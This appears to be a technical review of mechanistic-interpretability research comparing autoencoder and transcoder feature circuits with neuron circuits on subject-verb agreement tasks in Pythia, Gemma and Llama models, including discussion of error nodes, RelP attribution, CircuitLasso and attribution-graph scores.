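In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, features did no better than hidden-vector coordinates at isolating one named variable in one vector. Features had a large advantage in an earlier experiment on whole circuits, in which Marks and colleagues looked for the circuits that make a verb agree with its subject in Pythia-70M. About 100 nodes of a feature circuit recovered most of the behaviour, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to recover half. But those 100 nodes can include error nodes, each holding 512 numbers, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

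### Four agreement tasks

Each example is a pair of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject of the next verb is singular or plural.

| Task | Clean opening | Corrupted opening | Right verb for the clean opening | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like | likes |
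| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have | has |

In the third example, a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "do", because "managers" is plural. The score is the log-probability of one verb form minus that of the other, which equals their logit difference. Later papers have reused the four tasks, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls them a standard benchmark.

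### From autoencoders to circuits

Pythia-70M has six layers, and its hidden vectors have 512 coordinates. Marks and colleagues trained one autoencoder for the embeddings and three for each layer (for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream). Each of the 19 autoencoders has 32,768 features. For each token, the researchers could therefore build a circuit from 622,592 features and 19 error nodes, or from 9,728 coordinates.

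Most of the features are irrelevant to any given sentence. Adding up the averages the researchers report for each autoencoder gives about 1,860 active features per token. A feature with the same activation on the clean and corrupted inputs cannot have an effect, so it gets a score of zero. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that only about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example got a nonzero score.

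To choose a circuit, Marks and colleagues estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients, using ten points between the two inputs, and averaged the estimates over all the pairs. They kept every node whose average effect exceeded a threshold in either direction, so a circuit can include nodes that favour the wrong verb. A feature that matters at two token positions counts as two nodes. They built the neuron circuits the same way, with coordinates in place of features. These circuits have no error nodes because the coordinates add up to the whole vector.

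The researchers tested the circuits on sentences they had not used in the search. They replaced the value of each node outside the circuit with that node's average at the same token position. They repeated the test for a range of thresholds to see how faithfulness rises with size.

### A hundred nodes against 1,500

The version of the paper published in 2025 adds Gemma-2-2B to the original experiment.

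| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes of a feature circuit that recover most of the behaviour | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that recover half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes of a feature circuit to ablate to remove the behaviour | a few | a few |
| Neurons to ablate to remove the behaviour | hundreds | thousands |

A simple example shows how using features could reduce the number of nodes so much. Suppose the model stores whether the subject is singular or plural along one direction with equal-sized entries in all 512 coordinates, and later layers read it along the same direction. Each coordinate carries 1/512 of the signal, so a circuit has to keep 256 coordinates to pass on half of the signal, and an experiment has to ablate 256 to remove half. If one feature points in the same direction, a single node is enough for either purpose.

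On this account, the number of neurons a circuit needs should grow with both the width of the vectors and the number of layers, while the number of features should grow only with the number of layers. Gemma-2-2B has vectors 4.5 times as wide as Pythia-70M's and 4.3 times as many layers, so its circuits should need about 4 times as many features and 20 times as many neurons. The actual ratios were about 5 and 33. That is a reasonable match for such a crude account, although it rests on two models with different kinds of autoencoder.

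### What the error nodes contribute

In Pythia-70M, three error nodes together hold 1,536 numbers, more than the 1,500 neurons in the comparison. In Gemma-2-2B, 22 residual-stream error nodes hold as many numbers as 50,000 neurons. Marks and colleagues therefore also scored the feature circuits with error nodes removed.

Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did fairly little harm to faithfulness. Also removing the residual stream's error nodes sharply lowered the highest faithfulness a feature circuit could reach, however many features it contained. The comparison of 100 nodes with 1,500 therefore applies only to feature circuits that are allowed to include error nodes.

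Tests of the autoencoders suggest why the residual stream is different. The researchers replaced one vector at a time with its reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text.

| Autoencoders | Variance left in the error | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 8–17% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 1–15% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 4–15% | 0.24–0.58 |

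The residual-stream autoencoders leave out about as much variance as the attention and MLP autoencoders, but their errors harm the model far more. All the information that reaches later layers passes through the residual stream, so anything lost there is lost to the rest of the model. An attention or MLP output is only added to the stream, so an error in it leaves the information already there intact. When all the error nodes are removed, the residual stream loses information at every layer.

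The completeness result is much less open to this objection. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit removed the behaviour even when the researchers left every error in place, so the errors could not produce the behaviour without those features. *RelP*, which used a different attribution method to choose its circuits, also found that a few nodes were enough for feature circuits in Pythia-70M, while neuron circuits needed hundreds. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on a few features, but it does not show that those features could produce it without the errors.

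### Which neurons, and which layers

The neurons in this experiment are coordinates of hidden vectors, including those of the residual stream. The residual stream's axes are in theory arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect them to correspond to grammatical number. The experiment shows that learned directions do better than these axes, but not that they do better than MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later found small circuits of MLP neurons on the same tasks.

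Marks and colleagues also left the early layers out of the test. Nodes in these layers often respond to particular words, and the test sentences use different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. A node that detects "parents" does not help with a sentence about secretaries. They therefore measured faithfulness in Pythia-70M only from layer 2 onwards, and in both models they ignored the first third of the circuit. The scores measure how well the selected later nodes use what the intact early layers have computed. This does not obviously favour features or neurons, but both kinds of circuit would presumably need more nodes to cover the whole model.

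### A circuit small enough to read

Working out what each feature in a circuit responds to takes time, even for 100 nodes. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that left a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, and they interpreted the features among those nodes.

The features appear to implement an understandable algorithm with two pathways. In the first, features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural, and later features promote the matching verb forms. The second starts the same way, but other features detect where the relative clause begins and ends. Attention then carries the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. More than 85% of the circuit's features also appear in the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, so the model seems to handle the two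 constructions similarly.

A faithfulness of 0.21 is low. If the full model made the right verb 20 times as likely as the wrong one, and the empty circuit made them equally likely, a circuit with this score would make the right verb only 1.9 times as likely. The annotated circuit may describe a real mechanism, but the nodes it leaves out account for most of the model's preference for the right verb.

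The score also seems inconsistent with the main result, in which about 100 nodes recovered more than half of the behaviour. That figure is an average over the four tasks, and agreement across a relative clause is probably one of the harder ones. The nodes may also be counted differently, because the 86 include some in the embeddings and the earliest layers, which the faithfulness test ignores. In Gemma-2-2B, the annotated circuit for the same task has 223 nodes and also scores 0.21.

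The circuit diagram includes edges, which the researchers selected with a second threshold. But they measured faithfulness by ablating nodes, so the 0.21 is evidence about the selected nodes, not the edges between them.

Features seem easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers from an online community of machine-learning researchers to rate, from 0 to 100, how interpretable individual units in Pythia-70M were. For agreement across a relative clause, the 30 most important features averaged 62 and the 30 most important neurons 30. Random features averaged 53 and random neurons 33. An 86-node circuit of neurons would therefore be harder to interpret than the feature circuit, even if it were equally faithful.

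### The same number of features and neurons

Another experiment in the paper ablates equal numbers of features and neurons, which largely avoids having to decide how to count the errors. The researchers trained a classifier on a model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then ablated the units that contributed most to predicting gender and tested the classifier on a balanced set of biographies.

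| Model | Units ablated | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender (ideal 50%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | none | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 55 features | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | none | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43 neurons | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43 features | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |

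Features did much better than neurons in both models. According to Marks and colleagues, neurons did worse because the ones most involved in predicting gender are also useful for predicting profession. The comparison is flawed because the researchers set features to zero but neurons to their mean. It also tests how cleanly ablating a few units removes unwanted information, which is closer to completeness than to faithfulness. Like the completeness result, it supports the claim that features separate concepts better than coordinates do.

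The researchers propose SHIFT, a method in which a person reads the features in the classifier's circuit and decides which ones to remove, without any balanced data. In Pythia-70M, SHIFT gave the same 88.5% accuracy on profession and raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. The researchers gave up on a version with neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

### Error nodes in later work

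Papers on feature circuits handle the errors differently, and the choice affects both size and faithfulness. *RelP* follows Marks and colleagues in treating each error as a node that the circuit can include or leave out. Attribution graphs built from transcoder features also have error nodes. Li and Subramani keep the errors fixed in all their feature tests (see the first section). The same error vector can therefore add one node to a circuit in *RelP* and none in Li and Subramani's work, although it gives the model the same number of values in both.

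In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) leave the autoencoders' reconstruction errors out of the graph. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on many sentences, records the feature activations, and fits a linear regression that predicts each feature from the features of an earlier layer. A penalty on large coefficients pushes most of them to zero or close to it, and the strongest of the rest become the circuit's edges. The method is fast because it needs no ablations and no gradients through the model. Whatever the features fail to reconstruct ends up in the regression's residual, along with all nonlinear effects.

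On InterpBench, the collection of small models with known circuits, CircuitLasso took a third as long as integrated gradients and made about as many mistakes, most of them missed edges. Averaged over 16 of the models, it found 40% of the true edges, compared with 49% for integrated gradients. Those circuits contain ordinary model components, so the test doesn't cover autoencoder features.

Yin and colleagues tested their method, CircuitLasso, in GPT-2 small on the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They report that its feature circuits are about as faithful and complete as those from the method of Marks and colleagues. To make the comparison fair, however, they removed the error nodes and the attention and MLP autoencoders from the older method. That left only the features of the residual stream, where removing the error nodes had done the most damage in Pythia-70M. CircuitLasso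 therefore matched a reduced version of the older method, not the version that produced the 100-node result. The paper does not specify whether the researchers ablated the errors or left them in place. If they left them in place, both methods' circuits would probably look more faithful than their features alone can explain.

Two other details weaken the result. Yin and colleagues scored the circuits on the same sentences they had used to find them, whereas Marks and colleagues used new ones. On new sentences, the regression that predicts grammaticality from the last layer's features was right 72.8% of the time. A version with coefficients shrunk almost to zero was right 69.1% of the time, so the features added less than four percentage points. Yin and colleagues' edge test sets coefficients to zero in the regression rather than changing GPT-2 itself, so it measures which edges matter to their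 approximation of the model.

On the biographies, CircuitLasso ignores the autoencoder errors entirely, because the classifier reads the features of one layer directly. In Pythia-70M, it reached 90.5% accuracy on profession after a person had chosen the gender features to remove, compared with 88.5% for SHIFT, and it found the features in 37 seconds instead of 258. The errors at that layer evidently contained little information that was useful to the classifier. This is consistent with the damage Marks and colleagues saw when they removed the residual stream's error nodes. The classifier's features come from an ordinary run of the model, in which every earlier layer received its full input, while an agreement circuit without error nodes has to pass the subject's number from layer to layer using features alone.

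## MLP neurons against autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B

The neurons that did much worse than features in Pythia-70M were hidden-vector coordinates, and Marks and colleagues chose them with integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from Stanford University and the research lab Transluce, changed both the kind of neuron and the selection method, and most of the advantage of features disappeared. On the same tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, about 200 MLP neurons recovered nearly all of the behaviour.

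### The experiment

For each of the four agreement tasks, the Transluce team used 300 pairs of sentences to score the nodes and 40 other pairs to test the circuits. They kept the highest-scoring nodes, mean-ablated the rest, and measured faithfulness and completeness at a range of circuit sizes. A unit that matters at two token positions counts as two nodes, as it did in Pythia-70M.

The team repeated this for circuits of MLP neurons, circuits of coordinates of the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream, and circuits of features that autoencoders had learned from those three vectors. The autoencoders came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight features for every coordinate, or 32,768 per layer. As in the Pythia experiment, a feature circuit could include any error node with a high enough score.

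Each circuit in this test contains one kind of node, and only nodes of that kind can be ablated. A circuit of MLP neurons therefore leaves the attention heads intact and depends on them to carry the subject's number to the verb. The Pythia circuits covered attention, MLP blocks and the residual stream together, so the 200 neurons in Llama are not directly comparable with the 100 nodes or the 1,500 neurons in Pythia. The fairest comparison is within Llama, between MLP neurons and the features of MLP outputs, because both describe the same blocks.

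Error nodes put neurons at a disadvantage when compared with autoencoder features, because a single error node in a feature circuit holds 4,096 numbers, while 200 neurons hold 200 in total.

### Neurons before the down-projection

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates, even though each block has more neurons (14,336) than output coordinates (4,096).

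The team's hypothesis is that MLP neurons form a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture itself singles out. Llama computes each neuron as

$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i$$

where g_i and u_i are two weighted sums of the block's input and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The function and the multiplication both act on one neuron at a time, so the choice of axes affects the result. A simpler nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, shows why. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (0, −1.41), which the function turns into (0, 0). Rotating back gives (0, 0) instead of (1, 0), so the network now computes something else. Rotating the MLP output, like rotating the residual stream, causes no such problem.

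Training can therefore give a single neuron a distinct function, but the down-projection spreads the neuron's signal across the MLP's 4,096 output coordinates. It multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the contributions of all the other neurons. A circuit made of output coordinates needs many of them to capture one neuron's signal, and each also carries contributions from thousands of other neurons.

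The attribution scores are consistent with this account. Scores for MLP neurons vary more than those for the other coordinates and include more extreme values, so a few top neurons account for more of the total. The highest-scoring neurons are also spread fairly evenly across the layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates are concentrated in the last two.

### How RelP assigns credit

Changing the unit narrowed the gap, but with integrated gradients, feature circuits were still somewhat smaller than circuits of MLP neurons. The Transluce researchers then switched to relevance patching, an attribution method that *RelP* describes and that they had developed at the same time.

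RelP keeps the form of the basic gradient estimate but changes the gradient:

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v_{\text{clean}} - v_{\text{corrupted}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v}$$

The gradient comes from a replacement model, a copy of the network with part of each nonlinear step held constant at its value on the current input. The copy gives the same output as the original on that input but has different gradients. The researchers use the copy only to choose the circuit, then test the circuit in the original model.

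The constants are chosen to keep the total credit the same as it passes back through the network. At each step, the input multiplied by its gradient should equal the output. Ordinary gradients often don't meet this condition, as these simplified examples show.

| Step | Example | Output | Input × ordinary gradient | Input × RelP gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 3 divided by its own size | 1 | 0 | 1 |
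| Activation function | SiLU of −1.28 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Attention | a value of 2 with attention weight 0.88 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| Product | 3 × 3, both from the same input | 9 | 18 | 9 |

- **Normalisation** divides a vector by its overall size. Doubling the vector also doubles the divisor, so the output stays the same and the ordinary gradient gives the vector as a whole no credit. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
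- **The activation function** SiLU multiplies a number x by σ(x), a factor between 0 and 1. Its curve is flat near −1.28, so the ordinary gradient there is zero even though the output is not. RelP holds σ(x) constant.
- **Attention** adds up values from earlier tokens, weighted by how much the head attends to each. In the table's example, the weight is σ(x) and the value is x, so a change in x affects both. RelP holds the weight constant and passes credit only through the value.
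- **A product** of two quantities that depend on the same input gets double credit, because the gradient counts the input's effect through each of them. RelP halves it. Without this rule, credit would double at every gated MLP block on a path, which makes a factor of 1,024 after ten blocks.

If attention weights are held constant, a unit that matters only because it changes where a head attends gets no credit through that head. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work this way, by changing what the name movers attend to. Holding attention weights constant may be one reason *RelP* reports smaller gains over the basic gradient estimate for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

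RelP can be much more accurate than the basic gradient estimate for MLP outputs. On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects of actual ablations was 0.006 for the gradient estimate and 0.956 for RelP. This comparison used whole MLP outputs, so it does not directly show how accurate the scores are for single neurons.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. MLP neurons also gave the smallest circuits when nodes were chosen without the corrupted sentences, and when zero ablation replaced mean ablation.

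### What a circuit's size measures

Switching attribution methods produced smaller neuron circuits with the same Llama model. A measured circuit size therefore depends on both how few units can perform the task and how well the search finds them. It is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that would score as well.

Suppose 100 neurons each carry 1% of a signal. A perfect ranking puts them first, so a circuit of 100 neurons recovers the whole signal. If a poorer ranking scatters them evenly through the top 2,000, the circuit needs 1,000 neurons to recover half the signal and 2,000 to recover all of it. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that the model spreads the signal over thousands of neurons.

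Using the same search for two units doesn't remove this problem, because the search may work better on one of them. RelP improved the circuits of MLP neurons, MLP-output coordinates and residual-stream coordinates. It helped the features of MLP outputs only slightly and those of the residual stream not at all. So part of the advantage features had under integrated gradients came from the search. A method that ranks features better could likewise put them ahead again.

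A better search alone did not close the gap in Pythia-70M. When the RelP researchers repeated the Pythia experiment on three of the agreement tasks, they still needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour. Like Marks and colleagues, they used hidden-vector coordinates as neurons. Together with the Llama results, this suggests that closing the gap took both a better search and a different kind of neuron, although the models are too different to be sure.

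The attribution method matters much less for edges between whole components. Transluce ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with Llama 3.1 and averaged CMD, the distance between circuit and model, over five tasks. RelP and the basic gradient estimate both scored 0.08, and integrated gradients over inputs scored 0.10. RelP had the best score outright on only one task, the ARC challenge set.

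Different methods can also choose different neurons, so a smaller circuit isn't necessarily a trimmed version of a larger one. Li and Subramani compared RelP with a version of integrated gradients on six tasks and five models. For the same task, the neurons in both circuits made up 16% of the neurons in either. If the two circuits are the same size, about 28% of each circuit's neurons are also in the other.

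In a follow-up on Pythia-1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller neuron circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, with 18 MLP neurons and one attention head carrying most of the signal. They used RelP only to suggest neurons, which they then checked with two interventions. The first replaces the circuit's activations with their averages and measures how much of the preference for the right verb disappears. The second replaces them with activations from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number and measures how far the preference shifts towards the other verb.

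Both of these tests leave everything outside the circuit running. The test of the 200 neurons in Llama was stricter because it ablated all other MLP neurons, so the 18 neurons do not show that Pythia-1B has a more compact mechanism.

Yao and colleagues also found that circuit size can change while behaviour stays about the same. They counted how many neurons at the subject's position a circuit needed to score at least 50% on both tests. In Pythia-1B, the count was 42 after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000. They interpolated these counts from tests of circuits whose sizes were powers of two, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, 20 of the 21 neurons also appear in the 41-neuron circuit, so the core of the circuit seems more stable than its size.

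### From 200 neurons to 100,000 edges

A list of 200 neurons does not show which neurons affect which, so the Transluce team scored an edge for each pair among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, up to about 500,000 pairs. The score is the share of the receiving neuron's activation that comes from the sending neuron, multiplied by the receiving neuron's attribution score. The best version of the method counted only effects that bypass the MLP blocks in between. These effects can still pass through attention heads, so one edge may stand for many routes through the model.

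The team kept the strongest edges and dropped any neuron left without incoming or outgoing edges. The circuit reached just over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. The paper describes this as 10% of the candidates, but 100,000 is 20% of 500,000.

This circuit is much larger than the 200-neuron node circuit, which would have only 19,900 edges even if every pair of its neurons were connected. The node circuit is therefore more faithful with at most a fifth as many edges between neurons. Ranking edges seems to be a poor way to find a small set of neurons, perhaps because a neuron's influence is divided among many weak connections.

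It is also unclear whether the test cuts individual edges. The team says it used the same evaluation for nodes and edges, but its formula replaces only the activations of whole neurons. If the edge test follows that formula, a dropped edge between two surviving neurons still carries information, and the 80% is evidence for the list of surviving neurons rather than for the 100,000 edges. If the test does cut edges, the 80% is evidence for the edges, but there are far too many for a person to read.

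### Can people read a neuron circuit?

Volunteers also rated features in Pythia-70M as much easier to interpret than neurons. But those neurons were again coordinates of hidden vectors, so the ratings do not establish how easy MLP neurons are to interpret.

Some neurons in the Llama circuits have clear roles. The Transluce team examined a 500-node circuit for subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase. Middle-layer neurons represent the noun's number at the subject and the preposition, and late-layer neurons represent the verb's number at the last word. One neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages.

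Other neurons are harder to describe. One has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive activations on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. An autoencoder feature is normally zero or positive, so it would take two features to represent both signs of this neuron. Counting each sign separately could raise the count from 200 neurons to as many as 400 units.

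The team also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept neurons whose attribution score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, and manually excluded 12 neurons that were active in every dataset. From the remaining 257, they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that other researchers found in a different model using cross-layer transcoders.

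Interventions support most of the labels. Rescaling the neurons in any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

These experiments show that the chosen neurons influence the answer, but not that they could produce it without the other 234. Because the researchers selected the 23 partly for their readable descriptions, the experiments also can't show how readable the whole circuit is. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

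The same four researchers tried to automate the work in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They grouped neurons that responded to the same parts of the prompt and had similar effects on the output. One language model then described each group, and another used the description to predict the group's behaviour. The table compares human and automatic descriptions of eight groups in the state-capital task by the average correlation between predicted and actual scores.

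| What the description predicts | Human descriptions | Automatic descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Which output tokens the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The automatic descriptions had an advantage because Arora and colleagues generated several for each group and kept the one that scored best. The method makes a neuron circuit easier to read by replacing single neurons with groups, which also changes the unit. A circuit of eight groups still contains every neuron in those groups, so grouping does not make it smaller.

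### How far the result extends

The Transluce team repeated the agreement experiment in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of MLP neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates. The team describes the neuron circuits in one place as similar in size to feature circuits and in another as approaching their size, so feature circuits may still be slightly smaller. Using autoencoders with four times as many features barely changed the size of the feature circuits.

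Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who build circuits from features, had already described raw neurons as a possible substitute for transcoder features, with some loss of sparsity, completeness or interpretability. Neuron circuits also avoid a problem the group acknowledges in feature circuits, which often contain so many error nodes that researchers cannot trace the important parts.

Two of these researchers, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), have since replied directly to the Llama result in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, and largely support it. They examined 13 public transcoders and found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies account for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size.

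This could help explain why neuron and feature circuits are similar in size, since they may contain many of the same units. But the evidence comes mainly from transcoders, while the Llama experiment used autoencoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similar pattern in autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, though with fewer copies.

The features that copy neurons are also the most reproducible. When the researchers trained a transcoder with about 32,000 features twice from different random starting points, 9,800 features appeared in both versions, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. When the transcoder had about a million features, only 22,000 appeared in both versions.

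Neurons can also preserve the model's predictions better than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token. This alone worked badly, but with a trained linear correction to the output, predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders. Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output more accurately, so some of what they reconstruct seems to have little effect on predictions.

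The evidence on interpretability is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) as evidence that neurons can match learned features on standard benchmarks if weak activations are ignored. Their own automated test on Gemma 3 4B gave a similar result for the strongest activations, but neurons were clearly harder to interpret than features across the full range.

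Features also represent some narrow concepts that single neurons do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. In Gemma 3 4B, three neurons represented the colour red but also responded to unrelated things. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner signal for "red". The researchers are unsure how much the model itself uses such combinations as units.

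## Attribution graphs built from transcoder features

In the experiments on features and neurons so far, researchers tested a circuit by ablating parts of the language model itself. To build an attribution graph, researchers first replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoders trained to imitate them, and then trace the circuit through this replacement model. A graph can therefore be faithful to the replacement model and still be wrong about the original.

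### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

The effect of an autoencoder feature on a later feature is hard to trace through an MLP block because the feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem with transcoders. A transcoder takes an MLP block's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few features, so the calculation no longer involves the neurons. The effect of one feature on another then splits into a weight that is the same for every prompt and an activation that depends on the prompt. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the researchers found transcoders at least on par with autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

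Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

At layer ℓ, x^ℓ is the residual stream, a^ℓ is the list of feature activations, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets a feature's activation to zero unless its input passes a threshold. In a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only the term k = ℓ.

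### From the substitute to a graph

The first step is to train the transcoder to match the MLP outputs with few active features, a step that isn't needed when the circuit's units are neurons. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for Gemma-2-2B would take roughly 210 hours on one H100 chip.

The remaining steps apply to one prompt at a time. The researchers run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and normalisation divisors, and hold them constant in the substitute, as RelP does in its replacement model. They also add an error node for each MLP block at each token, equal to the block's real output minus its predicted output. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a local replacement model.

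The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so every edge is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of the sending feature, and the weight w adds up all the routes from s to t that run through attention heads and the residual stream without passing through another feature. A feature is active when its incoming edges add up to more than its threshold. Besides active features, the graph contains the token embeddings, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they can't be traced further back.

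Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the edges' absolute values and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

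### A match by construction

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the chosen prompt. This is no evidence for the graph, because it would happen with any transcoder. If y is an MLP block's real output and ŷ is the prediction, the local replacement model uses

$$\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$$

The first block's output is therefore correct, whatever ŷ is. The next attention layer receives its usual input, and its frozen attention pattern matches the one it would have computed. The same argument applies to every later layer, up to the logits. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also pass this test, because the error nodes would hold the whole output of every MLP block.

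*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise attributes the exact match to the error nodes, which account for whatever the transcoders miss. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the match holds only on the given prompt, because the errors are specific to that prompt. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds such graphs for an image generator, describes the same three substitutions and notes that none of them changes the output on the given input.

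Even after pruning, a graph's match with the model's output isn't a real test of the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues remove a feature from a graph before scoring it, they add the feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and token, so a graph pruned to a single feature would still add up to the model's output. In an ablation test, by contrast, leaving any unit out of the circuit can change the output.

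### The replacement score and graph completeness

Since the output always matches, researchers measure how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two usual scores.

- The replacement score is the fraction of paths from the token embeddings to the output that run entirely through features, with each path weighted by its strength. Imagine walking backwards from the output and choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its rescaled strength. Every walk ends at either a token embedding or an error node, and the replacement score is the chance that it ends at an embedding.
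- Graph completeness is the fraction of each node's incoming edge strength that comes from features or embeddings, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. It gives partial credit to a path that is mostly explained but starts at an error node.

Both have an ideal value of 1. Graph completeness involves no ablation and has little in common with completeness as Marks and colleagues define it, which has an ideal value of 0 and requires ablating the circuit.

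In the toy network from the first section, a feature reconstructs 1.8 of A's output of 2, and an error node holds the other 0.2. The output receives 1.8 from the feature, 0.2 from the error and 1 from B. B receives 2 from the input, −0.9 from the feature and −0.1 from the error. The error therefore supplies 1/15 of the output's incoming strength and 1/30 of B's. B supplies 1/3 of the output's incoming strength. A walk backward from the output ends at the error node with probability 1/15 + 1/3 × 1/30, or 7.8%, so the replacement score is 92%. Graph completeness is 96%. In the ablation test, the same circuit without its error node had a faithfulness of 97%.

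These three numbers come from the same features and the same error. The replacement score is lower than faithfulness here because the error raises the output directly but lowers it through B. These two effects partly cancel when the network runs, but the replacement score adds their absolute values.

### Scores for transcoders and neurons

Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for an 18-layer research model, using 10 million features in each kind of transcoder. They give these scores for the graphs of one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Both graphs use the default pruning.

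| Substitute | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Features cover nearly the same share of each node's input in both graphs (completeness is 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer ones), yet the replacement scores differ widely. Path length could explain this. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If the probability of avoiding an error node at each step equals completeness, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the measured values. The calculation is crude and mixes two prompts, but it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter.

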